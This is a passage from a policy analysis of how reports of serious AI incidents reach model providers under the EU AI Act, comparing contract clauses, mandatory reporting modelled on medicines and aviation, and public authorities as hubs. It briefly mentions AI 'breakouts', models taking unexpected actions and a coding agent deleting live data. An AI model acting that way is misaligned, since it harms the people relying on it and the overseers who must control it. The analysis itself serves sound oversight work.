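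Other critics focus on how much discretion companies have. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts. The think tank cep writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that public knowledge of the incident depends on two companies' willingness to disclose technical information, which it considers a weak foundation for a security regime.

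Defenders of this view reply that signatories have committed to looking for incidents, and that the AI Office can check whether they are doing so before anyone gets hurt. Signatories must keep a record of their processes and key decisions and show it to the AI Office on request. The office could ask to see a provider's incident form, the number of reports it received last year, and the names of the databases it searches. The office's first requests for information covered how providers monitor the use of their models. A signatory that missed a death reported on the front page of a national newspaper would struggle to argue that it had reviewed the media. The Code also tries to encourage honest reporting by stating in its recitals that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

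This reply is convincing against a provider that does nothing, but much less so against one that does the minimum. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to "consider" the methods in Measure 3.5, which requires only "appropriate" monitoring. A company could search one incident database, publish an email address and hear nothing from its customers for years. The AI Office would have trouble telling whether the model was harmless or customers had not found the address. Companies outside the Code, such as Meta, have only the Act's general duty to keep track of incidents, which includes no list of methods for judging whether they comply.

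There is little public evidence of what providers do. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared several companies' practices with the Code's commitment on serious incidents and found no information about a framework for reporting them at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have had unpublished internal procedures, and OpenAI told the institute that it had protocols for AI safety incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a new internal framework to speed up reporting, according to Euractiv. The announcement concerned cases in which its own models had taken unexpected actions.

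The provider still depends largely on what other companies choose to report about incidents in their products. Measure 9.1 obliges a signatory to invite reports from the software firm, but the firm has not signed the Code and can ignore the invitation unless its contract with the model provider requires a response.

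## The view that contracts should carry incident reports to the model provider

The software firm in the hospital example can ignore the model provider's invitation to report because it never promised to respond. A contract could contain that promise. The firm has a contract with the company that sells it access to the model, and the hospital has one with the firm. If each contract obliged the buyer to report serious harm to the seller, the hospital would have to tell the firm about the death, and the firm would have to tell the company that sells it access.

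### What contracts offer that the AI Act does not

Every paid link in the chain already has a contract, so the two parties at each link know each other. The hospital may not know which model wrote the letter, but it knows which firm it pays for the software. Contracts can also require reports on products that the Act's reporting rules leave out, so the hospital's contract with the software firm could cover the letter assistant even though those rules probably don't.

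The parties can also define harm in terms that suit the product. A hospital could agree to report any wrong dose that reached a patient, and a company that buys a coding agent could agree to report the deletion of live data. Staff would find either instruction easier to apply than the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49).

No new law is necessary, and the first contract in the chain could change quickly. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of its models, allow the company to update them for all its customers with 30 days' notice. It could have a reporting clause in force long before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. Contracts further down the chain would take longer to change, because the software firm may have multi-year contracts with hospitals and would usually need each hospital's consent to amend them.

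The Code of Practice already anticipates agreements of this kind. In a recital of the Safety and Security chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories recognise the importance of working with licensees, downstream modifiers and downstream providers. This cooperation "may involve entering into agreements to share information" relevant to systemic risk, with proportionate protection for sensitive information. The recital does not require such agreements, and it does not mention deployers such as the hospital. A single wrong dose may also fall outside "systemic risk", but a provider can still ask its customers for more than the recital describes.

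Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes contracts as a "practical governance mechanism" along the whole supply chain. In his account, the model provider sets out the intended use and limits in writing, and the company that builds the product passes them on to the deployer, perhaps with further instructions. For information going back up the chain, he points to logs and the monitoring duties of providers of models with systemic risk, rather than to contracts.

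Contracts would also be easier for the AI Office to check than a provider's internal monitoring. The large providers publish their standard terms, so an official could quickly see whether they include a reporting clause.

### What the terms require in late 2026

Anthropic's commercial terms do not oblige customers to report harm. A customer must "promptly notify Anthropic" if it believes that someone has compromised its account or is attacking it in a way that may affect the service. Customers give feedback on the service at their "sole discretion". They must cooperate with reasonable requests for information that support compliance with the Usage Policy, Anthropic's rules on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic could therefore ask the software firm about the letter assistant, but it would first need a reason to do so.

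The Usage Policy asks people who believe an output is inaccurate, biased or harmful to "please notify us" by email or through a button in the product, according to *Reporting Mechanism for Harmful Outputs* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The request sets no deadline.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement places similar obligations on customers. They must promptly notify OpenAI of unauthorised access to their accounts or to the services. The agreement makes them solely responsible for how they use outputs and for judging whether outputs are accurate enough for their purposes. According to ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI has since replaced this version with one dated 1 December 2025, so the wording may have changed.

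OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, prevail over the main agreement where the two conflict. They contain no duty to report harm either. Users "can report" customised chatbots that break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* offer "a simple way to report misuse", but the company may not count a malfunction, such as a wrong dose in a letter, as misuse.

*EU AI Act*, an OpenAI help page for European customers, has a contact form for copyright complaints and for support related to the Act, including requests for model documentation. Security incidents go through a separate, encrypted channel. The page does not mention deaths or injuries. The software firm could try the general support form, but the page gives no indication that OpenAI wants to hear about the patient.

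xAI (2025) also has a clause under which customers must "promptly notify" the company. It comes directly after the rules on keeping passwords confidential. All three companies thus put a duty to notify next to their rules on customer accounts, where its main purpose is to protect the service from intruders.

Notice clauses can also require the model provider to inform its customers. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* commits the company to notifying customers of personal data breaches without undue delay. Companies in this market can clearly agree on notice duties when both sides find them useful.

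A software firm that buys model access through a cloud platform may have agreements with both the platform and the model provider. Anthropic (2024), for example, had its own terms for customers who used its models on Google's Vertex platform, and these customers also had to answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information. The firm in the hospital example could have a similar contract with the model provider, and a reporting clause in it would let incident reports reach the provider without going through the platform.

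Some information already passes from platform to provider. Under an older copy of Anthropic's terms for Amazon's Bedrock platform, Amazon sends Anthropic usage data, including notifications about how much a customer uses the service and whether anyone has submitted harmful content, but not the customer's inputs and outputs. A doctor's note about a patient's medication is not harmful content, so these notifications would probably not alert Anthropic to the wrong dose. They are also based on what Amazon observes in the service, and the death happened outside it. Whether a platform must forward a customer's report of harm depends on its agreement with the model provider, to which the customer is not a party.

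### What a workable clause would contain

The following invented clause could stand in the contract between the software firm and the model provider:

> If the customer learns or suspects that an output of the model contributed to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights, it will notify the model provider within three days, even if it does not yet know the cause. It will describe the harm, name the model version, and keep the related inputs and outputs until the model provider finishes investigating. The model provider will keep the notice confidential, but may report the incident to authorities and warn other customers without naming the customer. A notice is not an admission of fault. The customer will place the same duty on its own business customers.

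A suspicion is enough to trigger a report because the firm will rarely have proof at the start, and ruling out an error in the patient record first might take a month. The clause lists the harms to report so that nobody has to decide whether an event is a "serious incident" in law. A wider trigger, such as any incorrect output, would catch near misses but could leave the provider with too many trivial reports. For a letter assistant, the parties could add specific near misses to the list, such as wrong doses that a pharmacist caught in time.

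Three days is an arbitrary figure, but a specific deadline matters because the current clauses use "promptly", which a firm's lawyers could stretch to several weeks while they investigate. The firm can meet a short deadline if the contract accepts an incomplete first notice, as the Code does for the provider's own first report.

The minimum content should match what the provider must later send to the AI Office. Measure 9.2 of the Code lists nine items that a signatory must document and report to the best of its knowledge, and Measure 9.3 requires the first seven in the initial report:

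- the start and end dates of the incident;
- the harm and the victim or affected group;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the available material on the model's involvement;
- the signatory's response;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

Only the firm and the hospital are likely to know the dates, the harm and most of the chain of events. The provider can supply the last two items itself.

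The software firm has to know which version of the model wrote the letter. It would help to follow Punzi and colleagues' checklist for recruitment tools, under which the maker records the vendor, name and version of each outside model, along with the settings and prompts it used. With such records, the firm could fill in the technical part of a notice in an hour. If it always used the newest version without recording which one that was, it might never find out which version wrote the letter.

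Keeping logs matters because the provider's final report needs a root cause analysis that includes the inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract, are a useful precedent because they required a party that wanted the other to cover a legal claim to cooperate, "including preserving and sharing the applicable Customer Content". The May 2025 agreement requires only reasonable cooperation. Teichmann points out that deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, while Code signatories keep their incident documentation for at least five years. A clause that ties the retention period to the end of the investigation avoids the gap between these periods. Under a zero data retention agreement, the customer's copy may be the only one.

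The invented clause needs a separate sentence on confidentiality because Anthropic's standard terms could obstruct the report. Those terms treat a customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may disclose them as far as the law requires, so it could make a mandatory report to the AI Office. It is less certain that this exception would let Anthropic use the letter to explain a near miss, which the Code asks for and the Act does not, or to warn other customers. A customer can also ask Anthropic to destroy its confidential information, and Anthropic may refuse only where it must keep the material to comply with the law or where copies remain in automatic backups. The clause would need to take priority over these terms. It would not settle whether data protection law lets the hospital share a patient's data.

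The sentence on fault extends the Code's recital on admissions of wrongdoing to a customer's notice to its supplier, which the recital does not mention. The clause could stop the model provider from using the notice as an admission of fault in a dispute with the firm. It could not bind the patient's family, who did not sign the contract, and a court might still order the firm to hand over the notice.

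A reporting duty could reach the hospital if the model provider required the software firm to include it in its contract with the hospital. OpenAI already uses this kind of requirement for another purpose. Customers who create synthetic voices with its Prompt-to-Voice feature must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and require their own users to do the same.

### Forty-five days and one report in eight

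Even if every contract contained a reporting clause, the news would take time to reach the provider. Suppose the hospital needs 5 days to notice that the letter gave a wrong dose. It then has 10 days to tell the software firm, which has 10 days to tell the cloud platform, which has 10 days to tell the model provider. If each takes the full 10 days, the provider hears on day 35. The Code's 10-day limit for a death starts only then, so the AI Office may not receive the first report until day 45, even if every company meets its deadline.

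The software firm learns of the problem on day 15 and can correct its own product. Other companies that use the same model may keep sending letters with the same error until the provider learns of it and can warn them or correct the model.

Some reports will also get lost on the way. If each of the three links passes on half of the reports it receives, one in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%) would reach the provider. The table shows how shorter deadlines and a direct notice from the software firm to the model provider change the result.

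| Arrangement | Provider hears | Latest first report for a death | Share that arrives if each link passes on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three contracts, 10 days each | Day 35 | Day 45 | 12.5% |
| Three contracts, 3 days each | Day 14 | Day 24 | 12.5% |
| Firm writes directly to provider, 10 days each | Day 25 | Day 35 | 25% |
| Firm writes directly to provider, 3 days each | Day 11 | Day 21 | 25% |

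Shorter deadlines save more time than a direct notice does, but they don't recover lost reports. To recover those, a contract has to remove a link from the reporting chain or make each link more reliable. If each of three links passed on 90% of reports, about 73% would reach the model provider, and at 80% only about 51% would.

The 50% is an assumption chosen to show how losses multiply. The calculation also treats every report alike. In practice, a company is more likely to pass on a report of a death than one of a minor injury, and the next company probably is too. More than one in eight reports of deaths would then reach the model provider, but fewer than one in eight reports of the milder cases that might have revealed a pattern earlier. The 5 days are also optimistic, since a hospital may need weeks to connect a death with a letter.

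### Who would agree to such a clause, and who would honour it

Unequal bargaining power partly favours a reporting clause, though it is a common objection to relying on contracts. A model provider sets standard terms, and a small software firm accepts them or goes elsewhere. Punzi and colleagues describe market and financial pressure to adopt the latest technology, and cite studies in which proprietary models outperform open-source ones, so going elsewhere has drawbacks. A provider that wanted a reporting clause could probably impose it on most of its small customers.

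The small firm has much less power to ask for something in return, such as the results of the provider's investigation. It could also be in a weak position with its own customers. A large hospital group that writes its own purchasing terms could strike out the duty to report incidents to the firm, and the firm would then have promised the model provider reports that it has no right to receive.

A greater obstacle is that the provider may not want the clause, since each notice could start one of the Code's deadlines. No current rule forces the provider to ask for notices in this form. The AI Office could encourage providers to do so by asking signatories why their terms require customers to report a stolen password but not a death. It could also include a reporting clause in the voluntary model terms that it may publish under Article 25(4).

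Fear of liability would discourage the software firm from reporting even if it had signed the clause. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, companies that use Anthropic's models in areas such as healthcare must have a qualified person review recommendations before they reach the people affected. OpenAI's service terms state that its services are not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition. If nobody had checked the letter, reporting the death could also reveal that the firm had broken the provider's rules.

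The consequences could be severe for a small company. Anthropic may suspend a customer that violates its Usage Policy. If the patient's family sued Anthropic over the violation, the software firm would have to defend Anthropic and pay the judgment. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement goes further and requires the customer to cover third-party claims related to its own application even if it broke no rule. Both contracts cap most other liability at the past 12 months' fees but leave these indemnities uncapped.

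Under Anthropic's terms, a firm that had paid €20,000 in the past year would normally owe at most €20,000 for breaking a reporting clause. A report that led the family to the model provider could cost the firm far more. Financially, the firm might do better to correct its product and not report the incident. If Anthropic found out, the dispute would go to arbitration in Dublin, and the AI Office might never hear of it.

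The same contracts give customers a stronger incentive to report intellectual property claims than serious incidents. Both companies promise to defend customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property. To get this protection, a customer must promptly notify the provider of the claim. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer can lose the protection if late notice seriously damages the defence. A software firm sued over a copied paragraph therefore has a good reason to contact the model provider at once, but the protection does not cover lawsuits over a death.

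Providers could apply the same idea to harm by promising not to suspend a customer merely for reporting an incident on time, or by giving up part of their indemnity when the customer has done so. These concessions would make the clause more credible, but they would cost the provider money, and a provider that gains little from hearing about incidents has little reason to make them.

Some harm also occurs where no suitable contract exists. A hospital that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines may have accepted a licence, but the provider may not know that the hospital uses the model. A patient's family has no contract with the software firm or the model provider, so the clause gives them no role unless the hospital acts on their complaint.

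If a nurse drafts the letter in a free chatbot account instead of the hospital's assistant, the nurse has accepted the provider's consumer terms and the hospital has not agreed to anything. A duty to report in those terms would be close to useless, because the nurse probably hasn't read them and few providers would sue a nurse for breaching the duty. But the chatbot is the provider's own product, and the Code requires signatories to monitor such products. The provider therefore has less need of a contract to find out what its model wrote, though someone would still have to tell it that the patient had died.

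## The view that the law should require such reports, as in medicines and aviation

A reporting clause in a contract works only if the model provider wants it and the customer honours it. A law could impose the same duty on every company, whatever its contracts say. The software firm would then have to report the patient's death even if doing so might lead to a lawsuit. Supporters of such a law often point to medicines and aviation, where EU law has long required companies to report harm and defects.

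### Where the report should go

Under the general duty that Meyers and colleagues propose, the model provider would learn of an incident because every company in the chain would have to share what the others need to resolve it.

Other proposals would send the report to an authority. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests a mixed system for the United States, in which organisations would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency, and could report others voluntarily. The Future Society, a think tank, gathered 36 experts in London in December 2025. Its resulting paper, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, recommends that regulators require both the leading AI companies and "downstream deployers" to track and report incidents, for example through new data fields in existing reporting systems. The recommendations had notable support in the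 discussion but are not a consensus of the participants. A report to an authority helps the model provider only if the authority passes it on.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how to interrupt AI agents, proposes that deployers report to the provider and the authorities at the same time, whereas Article 26(5) requires them to inform the provider first. The paper appears to mean the provider of the system, so the model provider would need a further report to learn of the incident.

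One argument for mandatory reporting concerns confidentiality. The Future Society points out that model developers know how the model behaves and deployers see what it does in practice, but their contracts typically stop them from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly claim that the fault arose elsewhere. A legal duty to report would override such contracts, as far as data protection law allowed. It would also apply equally to competitors, so a firm that reported a death would look less unusual than it does today.

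*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) also calls for governments to compel monitoring and reporting, and for companies to share detailed reports on incidents linked to specific AI outputs. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, makes a similar case to the UK government, drawing on aviation and medicine.

Researchers at Stanford University disagree about who should have to report. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, would require reports from core AI developers, who understand the models best, and keep reporting voluntary for integrators and users. They argue that downstream companies are too many and too varied to regulate easily, and that broad reporting duties can overwhelm an agency with poor reports.

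Their proposal fits the EU's problem badly because the model provider in the hospital example already has a duty to report but hasn't heard about the incident. They also say their structure mirrors the US rules on medical devices, but those rules bind hospitals as well as manufacturers. A US hospital that learns a device may have contributed to a death must tell both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer within ten working days.

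There is less disagreement about exempting the public from any duty to report than about which events the duty should cover. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), mandatory reporting typically applies to businesses, while users may report voluntarily. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate between those who would limit mandatory reports to serious harm, as the AI Act does, and those who would include every incident and near miss. Gailmard and colleagues would start with a short list of severe events and extend it later.

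### How medicines safety works in the EU

Under Directive 2001/83, the company that holds a drug's marketing authorisation, the official permission to sell it, has most of the safety monitoring duties. It must run a monitoring system and have a qualified person in the EU permanently in charge of it. The company must record every suspected side effect it learns of, such as liver failure in a patient taking the drug, and may not refuse a report because a patient sent it by email.

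A company has 15 days to enter a serious reaction to its medicine in EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database, wherever in the world the reaction occurred. The limit for non-serious reactions within the EU is 90 days.

The patient or the doctor can also report to the national medicines authority. Under EU law, member states must encourage such reports and may require doctors and pharmacists to make them. Package leaflets carry a standard text inviting patients to report. The authority then has the same 15 or 90 days to enter the case in EudraVigilance, where the company can see it. The company must also monitor the medical literature. For widely used substances, the agency screens a list of journals and enters the cases it finds.

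Under EU guidance, a report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Nobody has to show that the medicine caused the harm. The time limit for reporting starts when anyone working for the company, including a sales representative or a contractor, has those four facts.

That rule shapes the contracts between drug companies. One company often holds the authorisation while a licensing partner sells the drug in some countries. The two sign a safety data exchange agreement, which sets out how quickly each passes on cases, who reports them to the authorities, who screens the literature and who keeps the main database. The holder of the authorisation remains responsible regardless of the agreement's terms. If a partner acting on the holder's behalf takes 12 days to pass on a case, the holder has three days left to report it.

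A drug company therefore has a strong reason to demand fast reports from its partners, but a model provider has a reason to avoid them, because its reporting period under the Code starts only when the provider itself learns of the incident.

Lawmakers could copy the medicines rule and count the model provider's reporting deadline from when a downstream provider learns of the harm. Model providers would then probably add reporting clauses to their contracts without being told to. But a software firm that buys access through a standard online form is a customer, not a contractor acting on the model provider's behalf. A model provider with many thousands of customers could miss the deadline through no fault of its own. The rule would be easier to defend for cloud platforms, which sell the model under an agreement with its provider.

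### How aviation reporting works in the EU

Regulation 376/2014 covers events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, whether or not anyone was hurt. The people it requires to report them, including pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff, must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event, normally to their employer. The organisation then has 72 hours to inform the authority. If the organisation identifies a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days of the original report and, as a rule, final results within three months.

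The regulation also protects people who report. Employers may not penalise staff for an event they reported, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Subject to national criminal law, member states refrain from bringing proceedings over unintentional infringements that they know of only through a report. Authorities and organisations may not use the reported information to attribute blame or liability.

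Rules that protect employees who report, as in aviation, would not stop a model provider from suspending a software firm or claiming money from it on the basis of a report. A law that copied aviation would therefore have to forbid both.

The rule most like a duty to report to model providers is point 145.A.60 of the EU's regulation on continuing airworthiness, which applies to maintenance organisations. If a mechanic finds a crack in a landing gear part that endangers the aircraft, or could do so if nobody corrects it, the maintenance organisation must report it within 72 hours to its authority and to the holder of the design approval, usually the company that designed the aircraft or the part. This duty applies even if the maintenance organisation has no contract with the designer.

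The designer must then collect and analyse such reports, look for trends, and tell the European Union Aviation Safety Agency about conditions that are or may be unsafe. The agency can order every operator of the type to inspect or replace the part.

In the hospital example, the rule would require the software firm to tell the AI Office and the model provider at the same time, and it would also cover a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught. If the hospital noticed the error after five days and each company took the full 72 hours, the AI Office and the model provider would both hear on day 11. If contracts set the same deadlines instead, the AI Office might not hear until day 21. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already applies the idea to software by requiring manufacturers to report security flaws in components to the companies that make them.

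### How much gets reported

The best-known figure on unreported reactions to medicines comes from *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the reactions researchers found with those that had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not reached one. For serious reactions, the median was 80% in general practice and 95% in the hospital studies.

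The studies used very different methods, and all of them predate the EU's 2012 reforms, which strengthened reporting by patients. They mostly measured whether doctors reported what they saw, so the 94% figure covers the first step in reporting, before any company's legal duty begins.

Newer estimates vary more. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has estimated that about 10% of serious reactions and 2 to 4% of others are reported. Miller and colleagues (2020) found that the US vaccine reporting system captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation authority.

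| Event | Share that reached the reporting system |
|---|---|
| Drug reactions, median of 37 studies (Hazell and Shakir) | 6% |
| Serious drug reactions, five general-practice studies (Hazell and Shakir) | 20% |
| Serious drug reactions in Britain (MHRA) | about 10% |
| Anaphylaxis after vaccination in the US (Miller and colleagues) | 13–76% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after vaccination in the US (Miller and colleagues) | 12–64% |
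| Wildlife collisions with US commercial aircraft (cited by Wei and Heim) | 91% |

The pattern makes sense because some incidents are easier to recognise than others. Anaphylaxis usually starts within minutes of the injection, and a bird strike tends to leave a mark on the aircraft, but other drug reactions may look like the illness being treated. Among AI incidents, an agent's deletion of a company's data is easier to recognise than a wrong dose in a letter.

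Even so, a low reporting rate can reveal a recurring fault. Suppose that a model's confusion of units harms 50 patients across ten software products, five in each, and that each case independently has a 6% chance of being reported. A model provider that received every report would have an 81% chance of hearing of at least two cases, compared with about 3% for each software firm, which would see only the reports about its own product. These figures are only a rough guide because real reports are not independent, as one newspaper article can prompt several.

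Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) identified 462 medicines that companies or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013 because of adverse reactions, and for 72% of them the supporting evidence was individual case reports. In spring 2021, the European Medicines Agency linked AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine to a rare combination of blood clots and low platelets. Its safety committee had reviewed 86 reported cases of unusual clots, 18 of them fatal, from areas where about 25 million people had received the vaccine. Clinical trials with tens of thousands of participants could easily have missed a reaction that rare.

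The same system is poor at detecting harms that are already common. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Many patients have heart attacks without taking the drug, so doctors had little reason to suspect it in any one case. The system is also slow. In Onakpoya and colleagues' data, the median time between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal was six years.

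Legal duties seem to get companies to share information they have. According to one analysis that Wei and Heim cite, device manufacturers acting under mandatory rules submitted 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. Another analysis found that when US states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

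Voluntary reporting systems depend much more on goodwill than mandatory ones. The US aviation system that NASA runs has received over two million reports since 1975, but a railway system modelled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies.

Mandatory duties are also easier to evade when their terms are vague. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that told US regulators a defect did not exist or did not concern safety. One of them later recalled cars for that problem. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from reporting, and companies then did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. A software firm could similarly avoid reporting by blaming the death on the nurse who failed to check the letter. The medicines threshold leaves less room for this because a suspicion is enough.

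### Does an AI model resemble a drug or an aircraft part?

In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, CRESS, a French research centre, describes an attempt to apply five principles of drug safety to AI in healthcare. Applying them to a general-purpose model is harder than applying them to a medical AI tool, and the comparison with medicines is weakest on the question of who has to make the first report.

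A patient who has a bad reaction to a medicine usually has the box, which shows the drug's name and batch number. For biological medicines, EU law requires member states to ensure that reports identify the product by name and batch. The letter in the hospital example carries the hospital's name but may not show that software wrote it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's template for high-risk systems identifies the product by its database number, serial or batch number and software version. A hospital could fill in all of these without knowing which company's model the product uses.

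The software firm knows which model it bought, just as a maintenance organisation can read the number on a cracked part. The aviation rule therefore transfers fairly well to the link between the software firm and the model provider. The evidence from medicines raises concerns about the earlier link, between the hospital and the firm.

Reporting in medicine and aviation also depends on training. Pilots and licensed mechanics learn what to report, and doctors at least know that drugs have side effects. A nurse who finds a wrong dose produced by an AI system may put it down to a colleague's typing error. Ordinary users also tend to complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission survey cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If AI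 users behave similarly, requiring the company nearest the user to report would pick up far more incidents than a form on the model provider's website.

Drug companies and aircraft maintenance organisations need official approval and can lose it. The regulator has a list of them and can inspect their records. Software firms need no licence to build on a model, and most are not on any such list. Even if the law allowed the AI Office to fine a firm for hiding an incident, the Office would first have to learn that the firm existed.

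The products themselves also differ. A tablet has a fixed composition, and the company needs approval to change it in any important way. By the time the hospital notices the death, the model behind the letter assistant may have changed, and the software firm may have rewritten its instructions to the model several times. Model outputs also vary between attempts, so an engineer who repeats the request may get the right dose. A doctor can compare a case with the known reactions listed in a medicine's product information, but there is no comparable list for a model that people use for contracts, code and medication letters.

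Regulators also need to know how many people used the product. Without that figure, they can't distinguish a harmful system from a popular one that produces the same number of reports, a problem that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes. Drug regulators can compare reports with sales and prescriptions. A model provider can count its requests but may not know how many of them produced medication letters. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests combining data on where models are integrated, how people use the applications and what harm results. That would require much more information than the software firm's incident reports.

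*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of escalation criteria to ten AI incidents. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, but assessing cases one by one misses harm that accumulates over many small interactions, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot. The researchers point to the EU's rules for banks, which require firms to assess related computer failures together when they have the same cause.

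Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary system would suit AI. AI developers compete hard and share little, incidents cut across many industries, and the sector has almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's reporting programmes. They also find that systems designed both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible are rare, because fear of punishment discourages reports. The AI Act has both aims: the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of Article 73. Sending a report to the AI Office and the model provider at the same time would create the same tension, since the AI Office can fine companies and the provider can cut off the firm's access.

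A reporting duty would be easiest to introduce for organisations that regulators already supervise. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that reporting duties in their sample mostly run through channels built for other purposes and fall on companies that apply AI rather than those that build models. Gailmard and colleagues recommend extending existing systems where possible. A hospital already has staff who report drug reactions, and adding a field for the AI product involved would cost little. The software firm could then have 72 hours to pass the case on with the model's name and version. This would still miss a small company that sells a general assistant directly to the public, unless the duty covered every firm that builds on a systemic-risk model.

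## The view that public authorities should collect and pass on the reports

A software firm that reports a death to its model supplier is giving that information to a company that can suspend its access and claim money from it. The firm could instead report to a public authority, which would then inform the model provider. CSET and the Future Society already propose sending reports to authorities, and the AI Act contains parts of such a system, but lawmakers designed those parts for purposes other than informing model providers.

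### What an authority could see that companies cannot

Suppose five firms sell competing letter assistants that all run on the same model, and each firm hears of two wrong doses. No firm would tell the other four, because they could use the news to win its customers. An authority that received all ten reports could see that the products share a model.

An authority could also help when companies blame each other. It could ask the hospital for the letter, the software firm for its logs and the model provider for its test results, and compare them. Confidentiality clauses in their contracts may prevent the companies from doing this themselves.

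The authority would probably have to be an EU body, since the Act divides supervision of AI systems among many national ones. Under Article 74, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 72 AI Act*, the authority that supervises medical devices normally also supervises the AI in them, and financial supervisors are responsible for banks' credit-scoring tools. Data protection authorities may supervise systems that assess asylum applications. Ten incidents involving one model could therefore reach ten offices, and each might treat its own case as isolated.

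### From a national authority to the AI Office

Once the high-risk rules apply, the market surveillance authority will have seven days to take appropriate measures after the employer and the software firm report that the CV-ranking tool rejects qualified women. The authority must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body.

The most important step for a public hub is in Article 73(11), which requires national authorities to "immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident", whether or not they have acted on it. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the institution that supervises the models should also receive reports about many firms' products. No article requires the Commission to check whether the incidents involve the same model.

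The words "any serious incident" could cover the death in the hospital example, if the patient's family had complained to a national authority. But Article 73 as a whole concerns high-risk systems, and the letter assistant is probably not one, so an authority could reasonably conclude that it need not notify the Commission.

Even a notice that reaches the Commission may not identify the model. The draft form for high-risk systems, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, identifies the product but not the underlying model, although the firm could name the model when explaining the cause. The form for model providers' own reports includes a question about which model was involved, because it follows the Code of Practice, but the provider fills in that form only after learning of the incident.

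Article 73(11) also refers to the EU's rapid-alert procedure for dangerous products, under which authorities must supply all available details, including the product's supply chain. A model could count as part of that chain, but the authority can pass on only what the firm has disclosed. The European Commission also wants incident monitoring to align, where possible, with the OECD's reporting framework. A common format would make reports easier to compare across borders. The guidance is apparently still a draft, so the Commission could add a field for the model's name without changing the law.

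### What national authorities can ask of the AI Office

An authority investigating the CV tool may be unable to explain the rejections without information about the model. If it has tried to get this information and failed, Article 75(3) allows it to send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which can enforce access. The AI Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. It may have to question the model provider, which would then learn that something was wrong with a product built on its model.

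This procedure covers only high-risk systems. For other systems, such as the letter assistant, Article 88(2) lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers where this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's work. The Commission does not have to agree.

The 2026 amendment changed Article 75 mainly for companies that make both the model and the system. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises systems whose maker also developed the model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some exceptions, including medical devices, critical infrastructure and certain systems of financial institutions. Digital Policy Alert (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date of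 the AI Office's exclusive competence.

If such a company's high-risk system causes a serious incident, the company reports directly to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the national authority where the company or its legal representative is based. A national authority that suspects a breach by such a company can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will. These rules simplify supervision where the model provider is closest to the harm and most likely to know about it already. They do little in the hospital example, where the software firm and the model provider are unrelated.

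### Are the national authorities ready?

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Spain has had a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, since 2024. Denmark and Italy named theirs in 2025, and Finland's received supervisory powers in January 2026. Other countries were late, and the amending regulation gives the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A legally established authority may also lack the technical staff to investigate a model.

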